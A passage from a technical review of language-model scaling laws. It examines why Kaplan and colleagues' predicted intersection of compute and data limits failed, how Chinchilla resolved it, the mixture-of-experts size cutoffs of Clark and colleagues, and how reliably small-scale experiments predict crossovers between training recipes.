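with C in PF-days and D in tokens. The result depends on how many tokens an efficient run uses, for which the paper has two slightly different formulas. The table gives the recalculated intersection for each, and for a third case with about half as much data as the second.

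| Tokens used | Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.26 | 110,000 | 6 trillion | 810 billion | 1.49 |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.27 | 11,000 | 1.2 trillion | 250 billion | 1.67 |
| 1.1 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.27 | 1,100 | 210 billion | 73 billion | 1.87 |

The published compute, model size and loss match the second row, while the published 10¹² tokens are closer to the first.

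The first two formulas both assume the "critical" batch size, so batch size (the number of tokens a model processes before each update) doesn't explain why they differ. The critical size is a compromise between training speed and efficient use of compute, and it requires twice as many tokens as training with very small batches. Dividing the compute by the paper's model size gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens at 1 PF-day, which agrees with the second formula. Counting the doubling twice would give 4.4 × 10¹⁰, which may be the mistake behind the first formula, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The third row assumes very small batches.

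Doubling the data lowers the limit on loss by only about 6% but moves the intersection by a factor of 15 if the exponents stay the same. With the second formula, the two lines are 0.227 apart in log loss at 1 PF-day and their slopes differ by 0.0243, so they meet at x* = 0.227/0.0243, or about 9.3, which corresponds to 11,000 PF-days. Rounding the slope of the data limit to −0.03, as in the paper's text, would move the intersection to 85,000 PF-days. Changing the model-size exponent of 0.73 by 5% either way, with the lines fixed at 1 PF-day, puts it anywhere from 3,500 to 53,000 PF-days. The warning about an order of magnitude was therefore reasonable for small errors in the exponents.

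The extrapolation was also long. The paper's largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, would have used about 14 PF-days of compute at the paper's standard run length. The intersection in the second row is at 800 times that much compute.

### Early attempts to explain the contradiction

Later in 2020, several of the same researchers found the contradiction again in models that generate small images (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). They pointed out that fitting power laws inevitably produces the intersection. They also changed their model-size exponent by 5% in each direction and found the projection extremely sensitive to it.

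Henighan and colleagues suggested, though they said they were not certain, that training becomes more efficient as models grow. A small model needs several passes through its data to learn most of what it can from them. A large enough model would learn nearly all of it in one pass, and its loss would then follow the data limit. Near the intersection, the curve for efficient training would bend and merge with the limit, and developers would have to add data faster.

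In *the scaling inconsistency*, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the idea to quarrying. A better machine gets more stone out of a quarry, but once it extracts nearly everything, getting more requires a bigger quarry. Nostalgebraist predicted that developers would soon spend more of their additional compute on data, and tentatively suggested that scaling on text alone would not remain productive much beyond GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. GPT-3 had been trained on 300 billion tokens, and the post listed all of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, at 410 billion.

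The first prediction was right, but the second was not. Within two years, Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. They also found that developers should have been adding data faster even at scales far below the intersection.

### How Chinchilla removed the contradiction

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and recorded which model had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each one. Loss was high for models that were too small or too large, and the lowest point between them gave the best size. Third, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the runs.

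The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 in the three analyses, compared with C^0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. (Besiroglu and colleagues later revised the third figure to 0.51.) Data and model size should therefore grow at about the same rate, roughly as the square root of compute. The second analysis gave exponents of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, so the result did not depend on one dataset.

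Two comparisons supported the new rule. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, and one with 4.74 billion, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended. The smaller model had the lower final loss. They then compared Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, with Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The two used about the same compute, but Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

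The old rule would have recommended an even larger model than Gopher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the rule to N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73, with C in FLOP. At Chinchilla's compute budget, this formula gives about 800 billion parameters.

Faster data growth makes the two lines nearly parallel. If D grows as C^0.5, the data limit falls as C^(−0.0475), compared with C^(−0.050) for efficient training. With 20 tokens per parameter and Kaplan and colleagues' other constants, the lines would meet only beyond 10³⁶ PF-days. That number has no practical meaning, but it shows how strongly the prediction depended on the exponent for data. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that data should grow as C^0.54 to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and does worse on new text. That rate is close to Hoffmann and colleagues' answer, and its conflict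 with C^0.27 produced the contradiction.

The contradiction cannot arise in the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. An infinitely large model trained on D tokens would have a loss of E + B/D^β, and any real model's loss is higher by A/N^α. The loss under efficient training therefore stays above the data limit at every scale. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted the laws for compute, model size and data separately, so nothing kept them consistent outside the range of the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the new rule is simple because α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant.

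### Why the first exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs, which lowered the rate over about 130 billion tokens. They took the losses of shorter runs from partway through this schedule, before the rate had come down, so those losses were higher than they would have been with a schedule matched to the shorter run. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether the schedule changed the exponent.

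Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it. They reproduced the older method with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a dataset of web text.

| Correction, added to those above it | Model-size exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
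| None (Kaplan and colleagues' method) | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but undid their own first two corrections, they got 0.717, close to the adjusted figure.

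The learning-rate decay made little difference, since the final row reproduces Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent with a constant learning rate. The other corrections mattered much more. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for some of the small models. Those models had to train on extra data to finish the warmup, which made the best amount of data appear to grow slowly as models got larger. The fixed batch size also left small models with too few updates.

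The final layer, which turns a model's internal state into a prediction for each word in its vocabulary, takes about 10% of the compute in the larger models but up to about 90% in the smallest. Leaving it out reduces the apparent model size and compute by the same factor. On logarithmic axes, this shifts the small-model end of the line down and to the left along a slope of 1, so a line with a true slope of 0.5 becomes steeper.

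Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed the effect of this miscounting without any large experiments. They generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula, left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the count, and kept to the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues used. A power law fitted to these curves had an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the formula's constants they used, while the true exponents were 0.46 and 0.51.

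In this analysis, the omitted parameters make up half the model when the rest of it has about 10 million parameters, and a negligible share of very large models. The relationship between apparent size and compute is therefore curved, so a straight line fitted to small models has the wrong slope for large ones. Pearce and Song also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found the same discrepancy in models with only two layers.

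The two explanations differ in emphasis but are compatible. Pearce and Song did not consider the warmup, and their experiments were about a thousand times smaller than Porian and colleagues'. Both teams found that the miscounting was the largest cause and that the learning-rate decay was not essential.

Noise caused almost none of the error. The first row of the table comes from a fit that explains 99.9% of the variance, and its 95% interval is far from 0.5. Any interval for the intersection based on that fit would have been narrow but wrong. Using larger models would have reduced the error, because the final layer and the warmup matter less as models grow.

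### Training runs near and beyond the predicted point

Developers reached the compute predicted for the intersection within about two years. The table compares the number of tokens used in some large training runs with the number given by Kaplan and colleagues' second formula. Compute is calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Compute (PF-days) | Tokens used | Tokens under the 2020 formula |
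|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3,600 | 300 billion | 180 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5,800 | 300 billion | 210 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 6,800 | 1.4 trillion | 220 billion |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 9,900 | 270 billion | 240 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 440,000 | 15.6 trillion | 670 billion |

GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of the predicted intersection, and its loss was still consistent with both laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports the GPT-3 team's fit as L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048), which gives a loss of 1.73 at GPT-3's compute. The 2020 data law gives a lower limit of 1.64 for 300 billion tokens. Replacing the original compute law with the GPT-3 fit would move the intersection to about 68,000 PF-days with the first data formula and 5,700 with the second.

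MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, is the closest thing to a test of the prediction. It reached 10⁴ PF-days with almost exactly the amount of data the 2020 formula gives. But its loss on WebText2 is not available, so we can't tell whether the compute law had begun to bend. Its results do rule out that 10⁴ PF-days marked the limit of performance, because Chinchilla did better on all but one of the common-sense tests in Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison, with about a third less compute and five times as much data.

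After Chinchilla, developers stopped following the path on which the two lines were predicted to meet. Meta trained Llama 3.1 (2024) with about 40 times the compute at the predicted intersection. At that scale, the original compute law gives a loss of 1.39. With the 670 billion tokens that the old formula gives, the data limit would be 1.52, so the two laws would contradict each other. With the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used, the limit is 1.12 and there is no conflict. Some developers now move even further from the predicted intersection by training on well over Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

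The forecast was therefore right that the laws could not all continue to hold, but 10⁴ PF-days was not a useful estimate of when progress would slow. That estimate applied only to developers who kept following a recipe that was already inefficient at much smaller scales.

### The coincidence at 1.7

The loss at the intersection, 1.7, is almost the same as the floor of 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula. Both numbers are estimates of the entropy of text, but they refer to different text in different units, so their similarity does not confirm the conjecture.

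WebText2 contains web pages linked from Reddit, while Chinchilla's training data, MassiveText, also includes books, news and computer code. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so the two datasets' entropies should differ. The tokenisers also differ. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues used one of 32,000. The loss per token depends on how much text a token covers, and Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to rescale it. WebText2 has about 4.3 characters per token, so 1.7 nats per token is about 0.40 nats per character. If another tokeniser averaged 4.0 characters per token, the same text would have a loss of 1.58 nats per token.

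Neither number is precise enough for the match to mean much. The recalculated intersections have losses from 1.49 to 1.87, and Besiroglu and colleagues revised the Chinchilla floor to 1.82. The Chinchilla formula also conflicts with the idea that models would run out of things to learn near 10⁴ PF-days. For Chinchilla's own size and data, at 6,800 PF-days, it gives a loss of 1.92 with the published constants and 1.97 with the revised ones. These losses are 0.23 and 0.16 above their respective floors, so they could still fall further.

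## The size at which mixture-of-experts models were to lose their advantage

In the same year as Chinchilla, several of its developers predicted that mixture-of-experts models, an alternative to ordinary language models that needs less compute, would lose their advantage above a certain size. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) put that size at between 83 and 937 billion parameters, depending on the design. Later studies found that the advantage grows with scale when the amount of training data grows too.

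### Total, active and base-model parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several versions of some layers, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one or a few of them for each token. With 64 experts and one in use at a time, a layer stores 64 times as many parameters but does about the same arithmetic.

The size of such a model can therefore mean three things. The total parameters are all those it stores. The active parameters are those it uses on any one token, and they determine the compute. The base model is the dense model that would remain if each layer had only one expert. In Clark and colleagues' main experiments, the router picks a single expert, so the number of active parameters is practically the same as the number in the base model. Their law and cutoff both use this number, N. Their largest models had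 200 billion parameters in total, but no base model in the main experiments had more than 1.3 billion.

### The law and its cutoff

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with base models from 15 million parameters upwards and up to 512 experts, all on 130 billion tokens. They compared three kinds of router. S-BASE learns which expert suits each token and spreads the tokens evenly, RL-R learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and HASH assigns each word of the vocabulary to a fixed expert. For all three, the loss L followed

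log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where E is the number of experts and the logarithms are to base 10. The published version adjusts E slightly, because the benefit of experts levels off when there are very many, but this does not affect the cutoff.

The constants a and b are negative, so larger models and more experts both lower the loss. The constant c is positive, so the two benefits partly cancel. Collecting the terms that contain E gives

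(b + c log N) · log E

and the bracket is the benefit of experts at size N. For S-BASE, b = −0.108 and c = 0.009. With these constants, 128 experts lower the loss by about 15% for a base model of 15 million parameters and by about 10% for one of 1.3 billion. The benefit disappears when log N = −b/c, so the cutoff is

N = 10^(−b/c)

This is the crossover formula d/g again. At N = 1, the gap between the dense models and those with E experts is −b log E, and their slopes differ by c log E, so log E cancels in the ratio. The equation therefore puts the crossover at the same size for two experts as for 512. Above that size, extra experts would make a model worse, and Clark and colleagues concluded that no mixture could match a dense model that large.

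### How uncertain the cutoff is

The published cutoffs are 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH. The S-BASE cutoff is about 700 times the size of the largest base model in the fit.

The printed constants are too imprecise to reproduce these numbers. For S-BASE, −b/c is 0.108/0.009 = 12, which gives a cutoff of 1 trillion. But the unrounded value of c could be anywhere from 0.0085 to 0.0095. With b fixed, 0.0085 gives a cutoff of 5.1 trillion and 0.0095 gives 0.23 trillion, so rounding c to three decimal places leaves the cutoff uncertain by a factor of about 20. These figures are recalculated here and do not appear in the paper. Clark and colleagues do warn that an error in the second decimal place of b shifts the cutoff by orders of magnitude.

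Changing c alone overstates the uncertainty, because b would also change to keep the curves close to the data. The paper also lists the benefit of experts separately for five model sizes, which allows a better estimate. For S-BASE, the benefit shrinks from −0.035 at 15 million parameters to −0.019 at 1.3 billion. A straight line fitted to the five values against log N reaches zero at about 440 billion parameters. The last column of the table applies Fieller's method to this line and to the lines for the other two routers.

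| Router | Published cutoff | Cutoff from printed constants | Recalculated 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-BASE | 937 billion | 1 trillion | 44 billion to 68 trillion |
| RL-R | 85 billion | 32 billion | 28 billion to 1.1 trillion |
| HASH | 83 billion | 215 billion | 31 billion to 1 trillion |

The predicted cutoff also depends on the test text. Clark and colleagues fitted a simpler version of the law to the losses on five other collections of text. For S-BASE, the printed constants imply a cutoff of about 13 billion parameters on Curation Corpus and about 630 trillion on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles.

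All these intervals assume that the benefit shrinks in a straight line, which must reach zero somewhere. If it shrank by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in size, it would never reach zero. For S-BASE, such a curve explains 94% of the variance in the five values and the straight line explains 96%, so the data hardly favour a cutoff. For the other two routers, the straight line fits better by a wider margin, explaining about 98% of the variance compared with 95% for the curve.

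Clark and colleagues also trained one larger pair of models, with a base size of 7 billion parameters, and the RL-R model, with 64 experts, did much better than the dense one. They noted that if b had been just 0.01 closer to zero, the predicted cutoff would have been 9 billion, and the advantage at 7 billion should have nearly disappeared. The pair's training settings differed from those of the other models, so the result is only a rough check, but it makes a cutoff near the lower end of the RL-R interval less likely.

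### The effect of a fixed training length

Clark and colleagues wrote that the cutoffs depend strongly on the number of training tokens and should rise as that number grows. They had some evidence for this, since training their smallest HASH models on four times as much data lowered the loss by 0.07 with 512 experts but only 0.05 without experts.

Every model was trained on 130 billion tokens, so larger models had less data per parameter, from about 8,000 tokens for the smallest base model to about 100 for the largest. A model at the S-BASE cutoff would have 0.14 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. A shortage of data would probably hurt a mixture-of-experts model more than a dense one, since each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens. The experiments could not separate this effect from that of size, and the equation has no term for data. Of the six laws for mixtures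 of experts compared in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Clark and colleagues' is the only one that leaves out the number of tokens.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of each expert, which earlier designs had kept the same as the dense layer's, and found that using more but smaller experts usually worked better. When they chose the best model size, training length and expert size for each compute budget, the mixture-of-experts advantage grew with the budget. A dense model needed 20 times as much compute to match the mixture at 10²⁰ FLOP, and more than 40 times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP.

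They attributed Clark and colleagues' reversal to the fixed training length, arguing that with too little data, both kinds of model are badly undertrained and dense models perform better. But their own fitted constants don't give a reversal at 130 billion tokens. For a trillion active parameters and experts of the ordinary size, the constants imply a loss of 1.73 for the mixture and 2.01 for the dense model, and the dense model has a higher loss at every size. The fixed training length can explain why the benefit shrank in Clark and colleagues' data, but the prediction that it would reach zero also depended on Clark and colleagues' equation, which has no separate term for data and no floor on the loss.

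Krajewski and colleagues' law also calls for caution. Their largest models had 85 million active parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the fortyfold saving is extrapolated to about 500,000 times as much compute.

### Why the trend changed sign

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) shows more exactly how the trend depends on the data. The team trained more than 280 dense and mixture models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Their equation for the loss has one term for size, one for data and a shared floor. The size term has the same form as Clark and colleagues' law, and the data term has that form with tokens in place of parameters. For any fixed number of experts, the equation reduces to the Chinchilla formula. The table gives the exponents with which each part of the loss falls. The last row is calculated from the other two, because under the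 Chinchilla formula the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)) when compute C is divided optimally between parameters and tokens.

| What grows | Dense | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (α) | 0.182 | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| Training tokens (β) | 0.197 | 0.234 | 0.265 |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.0944 | 0.0976 | 0.0981 |

Dense models gain more than mixtures from extra parameters but less from extra data. Clark and colleagues varied only model size, so they saw the experts' benefit shrink. If size and data grow together, the mixtures' loss falls slightly faster than the dense models' loss. Since mixtures are already ahead over the range of the experiments, the curves do not cross at larger scales.

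The size term on its own has a cutoff at about 13 billion active parameters, above which more experts make it larger. But above about 1.9 billion tokens, more experts make the data term smaller, and at 130 billion tokens this reduction always outweighs the increase in the size term. With eight experts, the mixture's advantage falls from 0.077 nats at a billion active parameters to 0.039 at a trillion, and then slowly rises again. According to the fitted constants, dense models would overtake mixtures only if every model trained on fewer than about 3 billion tokens.

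The compute exponents differ by only 3 or 4%, which is small compared with the usual error in such exponents, so the difference alone would be weak evidence that the advantage keeps growing. But the constants from Krajewski and colleagues' separate experiments give a difference in the same direction, with compute exponents of 0.0633 for dense models and 0.0645 for mixture-of-experts models.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, reached the same conclusion from more than 300 models. They measured how many times as much compute a dense model needs to match a mixture, and found that this ratio rises with the compute budget. Their law predicted a ratio of more than seven at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. They tested this by training a mixture with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion, each on a trillion tokens.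 The mixture finished with a slightly lower loss using about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted ratio at one scale but doesn't test how the ratio changes with scale.

### Where dense models are still better

In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) observed a crossover within the range they measured, in the opposite direction from Clark and colleagues' cutoff. Across more than 2,000 training runs, mixtures with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models in every configuration. At 50 million and above, even poorly configured mixtures often did better. Li and colleagues suspected the amount of data was responsible, so they trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million models on five times as much. The results then resembled those for 50 million parameters.

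A memory limit can bring back a crossover at large model sizes, because a mixture has to store all its experts, including those it is not using. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their law to find the best number of experts for a model that has to fit on given hardware. The table shows their results, where 1 expert means a dense model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB of memory | 80 GB | 640 GB |
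|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The fitted law predicts that with 24 GB of memory, as on a high-end consumer graphics card, dense models do better from 10²³ FLOP upward. With 640 GB, as on a server with eight data-centre chips, it predicts that mixtures are still ahead at 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of these predictions extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the law, but they show that the answer depends on whether the developer holds fixed the number of tokens, the compute or the memory.

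A mixture's advantage also depends on whether compute is measured in arithmetic operations or in time on a cluster. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to mixtures with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of operations, the predicted loss kept falling as the share of inactive parameters rose, up to the limit of their data at 98.5%. But very sparse models spend more time moving data between chips, so a real cluster completes fewer useful operations in the same time. With the hardware fixed at four servers for five days, a less sparse design had a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest one. Both designs were mixtures, so the result does not show that dense models would do better, but the same overheads would reduce a mixture's lead over a dense model.

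### Trillion-parameter models and the cutoff

Mixtures of experts are now standard in large language models, as Li and colleagues note. Clark and colleagues' N is comparable to the number of active parameters in these models, not the total, which for some is about as high as the highest of the three cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, has hundreds of billions of parameters in total but only tens of billions active, according to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026). Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion in total and 32 billion active, which is below even the 83 billion predicted for HASH.

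These models also route each token to several experts and train on trillions of tokens, so larger versions would not test the original prediction either. Their success shows that mixtures remain useful at tens of billions of active parameters, as Clark and colleagues expected for all three routers.

A literal test would compare a dense model of about 937 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that has the same number of active parameters, each trained on 130 billion tokens. Each run would take about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Chinchilla and about a fiftieth of the compute for Llama 3.1. Large developers have enough compute for this but little reason to do it, because by Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, the best dense model for the same compute would have about 80 billion parameters.

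## A test of predicted crossovers between training recipes

Researchers can test crossovers between smaller models directly because training them takes less compute. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, fitted curves to two training recipes, extended them until they met, and compared the prediction with larger training runs. A recipe is a model's design and training settings, and the rules for changing them as the model grows. The fitted curves crossed at 4,000 to 5,000 exaFLOPs, but the actual crossover came at 200 to 300 exaFLOPs, 13 to 25 times less compute than predicted.

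### Where the fitted curves failed

Both recipes trained transformers on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. The recipe that Xiao calls Red made models wider and deeper in a fixed proportion, and set the learning rate with a formula found by search. Blue changed Red in three ways. It used a different activation function with larger hidden layers, quadrupled the weight decay (which shrinks the parameters slightly at every update), and rescaled the gradients (which the optimiser uses to update each parameter) to a standard size. In small models, Blue had a lower loss and was less sensitive to the learning rate, so it looked like an improvement.

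Xiao trained five models with each recipe, using at most 40 exaFLOPs per model, and fitted a power law with a floor to each set. Blue's loss began to diverge from its fitted curve at around 300 exaFLOPs, and Red's at around 1,000. Red was still close to its prediction at the observed crossover, so most of the error must have come from Blue, whose loss was higher than predicted. The predicted crossover was at no less than 100 times the compute of the largest fitted run, while the observed one was at five to eight times.

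Xiao gives no confidence interval for the crossover, so we can't tell whether a properly calculated one would have included the right answer. It would have been wide, because each curve has three fitted parameters and only five data points, which raises the standard-error multiplier from the usual 2 to at least 2.8. The equation may not have caused the error, since it did well in Videau and colleagues' tests near the best ratio of data to model parameters.

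Xiao did not find out why Blue fell behind. Rescaling the gradients might harm larger models, or it might require a different learning-rate formula. Because Blue included three changes, the large runs don't show which one was responsible. Xiao also notes that a fix could work up to 1,000 exaFLOPs and still fail at 10,000.

### Crossovers from learning-rate and weight-decay rules

The same paper has two other crossovers that are easier to explain. In one experiment, Xiao trained six-layer models of increasing width and compared a constant learning rate of 2/1024 with a rate of 2/D, where D is the model's width. The losses were almost the same up to a width of 1,024, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead. Above that width, the 2/D rate was better by a growing margin. The two rates are equal at a width of 1,024, so the curves had to meet there, and nobody needed to fit them to find the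 crossover.

With the constant rate, training also became unstable at a width of 3,072, or about 100 exaFLOPs. An extra normalisation step inside the model fixed the instability, but the constant rate still performed worse than the 2/D rule, so a developer who had tried only the extra step might have thought the problem was solved.

The other experiment compared two rules for weight decay. One followed muP, a popular method for keeping the best training settings the same as models get wider, and held weight decay constant at a value tuned for a width of 512. The other made it proportional to 1/D. Constant weight decay was better in small models and worse in large ones. Xiao says this is probably because muP assumes every model trains on the same number of tokens. Here the number grew with model size, so larger models trained for longer and constant weight decay shrank their parameters too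 much. Qiu, Chen and colleagues later found that the 1/D rule is close to the best choice for several optimisers (*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, 2025).

### Can every recipe be overtaken?

Xiao argues that crossovers like these are probably unavoidable. A training recipe specifies the model's width and depth, the number of tokens, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay at every compute budget, and so produces one curve of loss against compute. The budget determines one of these six settings once the others are set, which leaves five free choices. Unless a recipe reaches the lowest possible loss at every budget, a rival can beat it at some budgets even if the rival does worse at others. Practical recipes are rules of thumb, so Xiao expects their curves to cross. Kaplan and colleagues' rule for adding data,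 for example, seemed adequate until Hoffmann and colleagues found a better one.

The argument establishes that a rival recipe exists. It doesn't show that two particular recipes will cross, or at what scale.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* shows a poor scaling rule creating a crossover within the measured range. The researchers tested a looped model, which passes its data through the same middle layers twice. When they enlarged only the middle layers, the looped model started ahead of a standard transformer but fell behind at the largest budgets. When they enlarged all the parts in proportion, it stayed ahead.

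A similar question about optimisers is still open. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, long the standard optimiser, with ten alternatives. The best alternatives, such as Muon, trained models of 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but models of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. According to the paper's fitted curves, AdamW will overtake Muon by 7 billion parameters when both use Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters. The two curves have floors of 1.73 and 1.81, and a gap that large could create a crossover by itself.

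Other results suggest that Muon's advantage depends on how developers scale the other settings. Qiu and colleagues found that transferring those settings correctly from small models was crucial to keeping the gains in large ones. The model-growth study found that Muon's advantage stayed constant when models grew only in width, but shrank when they grew in both width and depth.

### How often small-scale rankings hold

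These examples can't show how common crossovers are, because researchers tend to write about the surprising ones. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) provide a much larger and less selective sample in *DataDecide*. They trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to three random seeds for each combination. They then measured how often results from a small model correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

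Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of datasets in the same order as the billion-parameter models did, using about 2% of the compute. Around 60 pairs therefore changed order. Some of these changes were probably noise, since for some datasets the scores of repeated billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation as high as 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the 80% that there were relatively few real crossovers. They also note that the measured trends crossed often, and that real crossovers are hard to distinguish from evaluation noise.

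Magnusson and colleagues tested eight ways of fitting scaling curves, and none led to better decisions than ranking the recipes at one model size with the same compute. Extrapolation should have an advantage over ranking, because a ranking from one size can't be used to predict a crossover. The basic method fitted loss against compute as a power law with a floor, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert loss to benchmark accuracy.

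The basic method's predictions for the billion-parameter models were wrong by 3.1 percentage points on average, even when the fits included every smaller size. The fits likely tied with ranking because they estimate each dataset's slope, which ranking ignores, but add errors of their own. If few pairs really cross, those errors can cancel out the benefit of estimating slopes. When the fits used the Chinchilla formula for the loss, the average error was 65 points. Every model in the study was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the fits could hardly separate the formula's model-size term from its data term.

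The reliability of rankings also depends on what researchers measure. Very small models were enough to predict accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but predicting accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, took much more compute. On two programming tests, the accuracy of small models was almost useless for predicting which dataset was better, but the probability that the same models gave to the correct answers predicted the order of the large models about 80% of the time.

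*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) describes more than 20,000 training runs and measures how well small and large models agreed on the order of datasets. The correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was below 0.75 when the small models used ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. So some apparent crossovers between datasets also come from how researchers train the small models.

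### Tuning and floors in small experiments

Lourie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model designs. Their smallest models, with 4 million parameters, were very sensitive to training settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models of 134 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not recover a reliable scaling curve. A curve was visible with 64 combinations, but an accurate one took 256.

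Poor tuning is particularly harmful to crossover predictions because it affects small models most, which raises the small-model end of a curve and changes its slope. If one design is harder to tune than the other, the difference between their slopes changes too.

With thorough tuning, curves fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss at 268 million well. This successful extrapolation, to about 60 times the compute of the largest fitted models, was longer than either of Xiao's. But even with thorough tuning, independent samples still gave different estimates of the floor. According to Lourie and colleagues, these estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off, and small models are far from that point.

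They therefore could not tell whether post-norm transformers would eventually overtake pre-norm ones. They recommended pre-norm anyway, because it was easier to tune and had the lower loss at scales near the data, where the curves are most reliable. The whole comparison used about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model.

Liew and Kato had a similar problem in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), which studies using a trained small model as the starting point for a larger one. They compared starting models trained for different lengths of time. Adding one parameter to their original equation left the overall fit about the same, but it improved the fit for the longest runs and made the curves cross. The predicted crossover would take too much compute to reach, and noise in that region would hide it.

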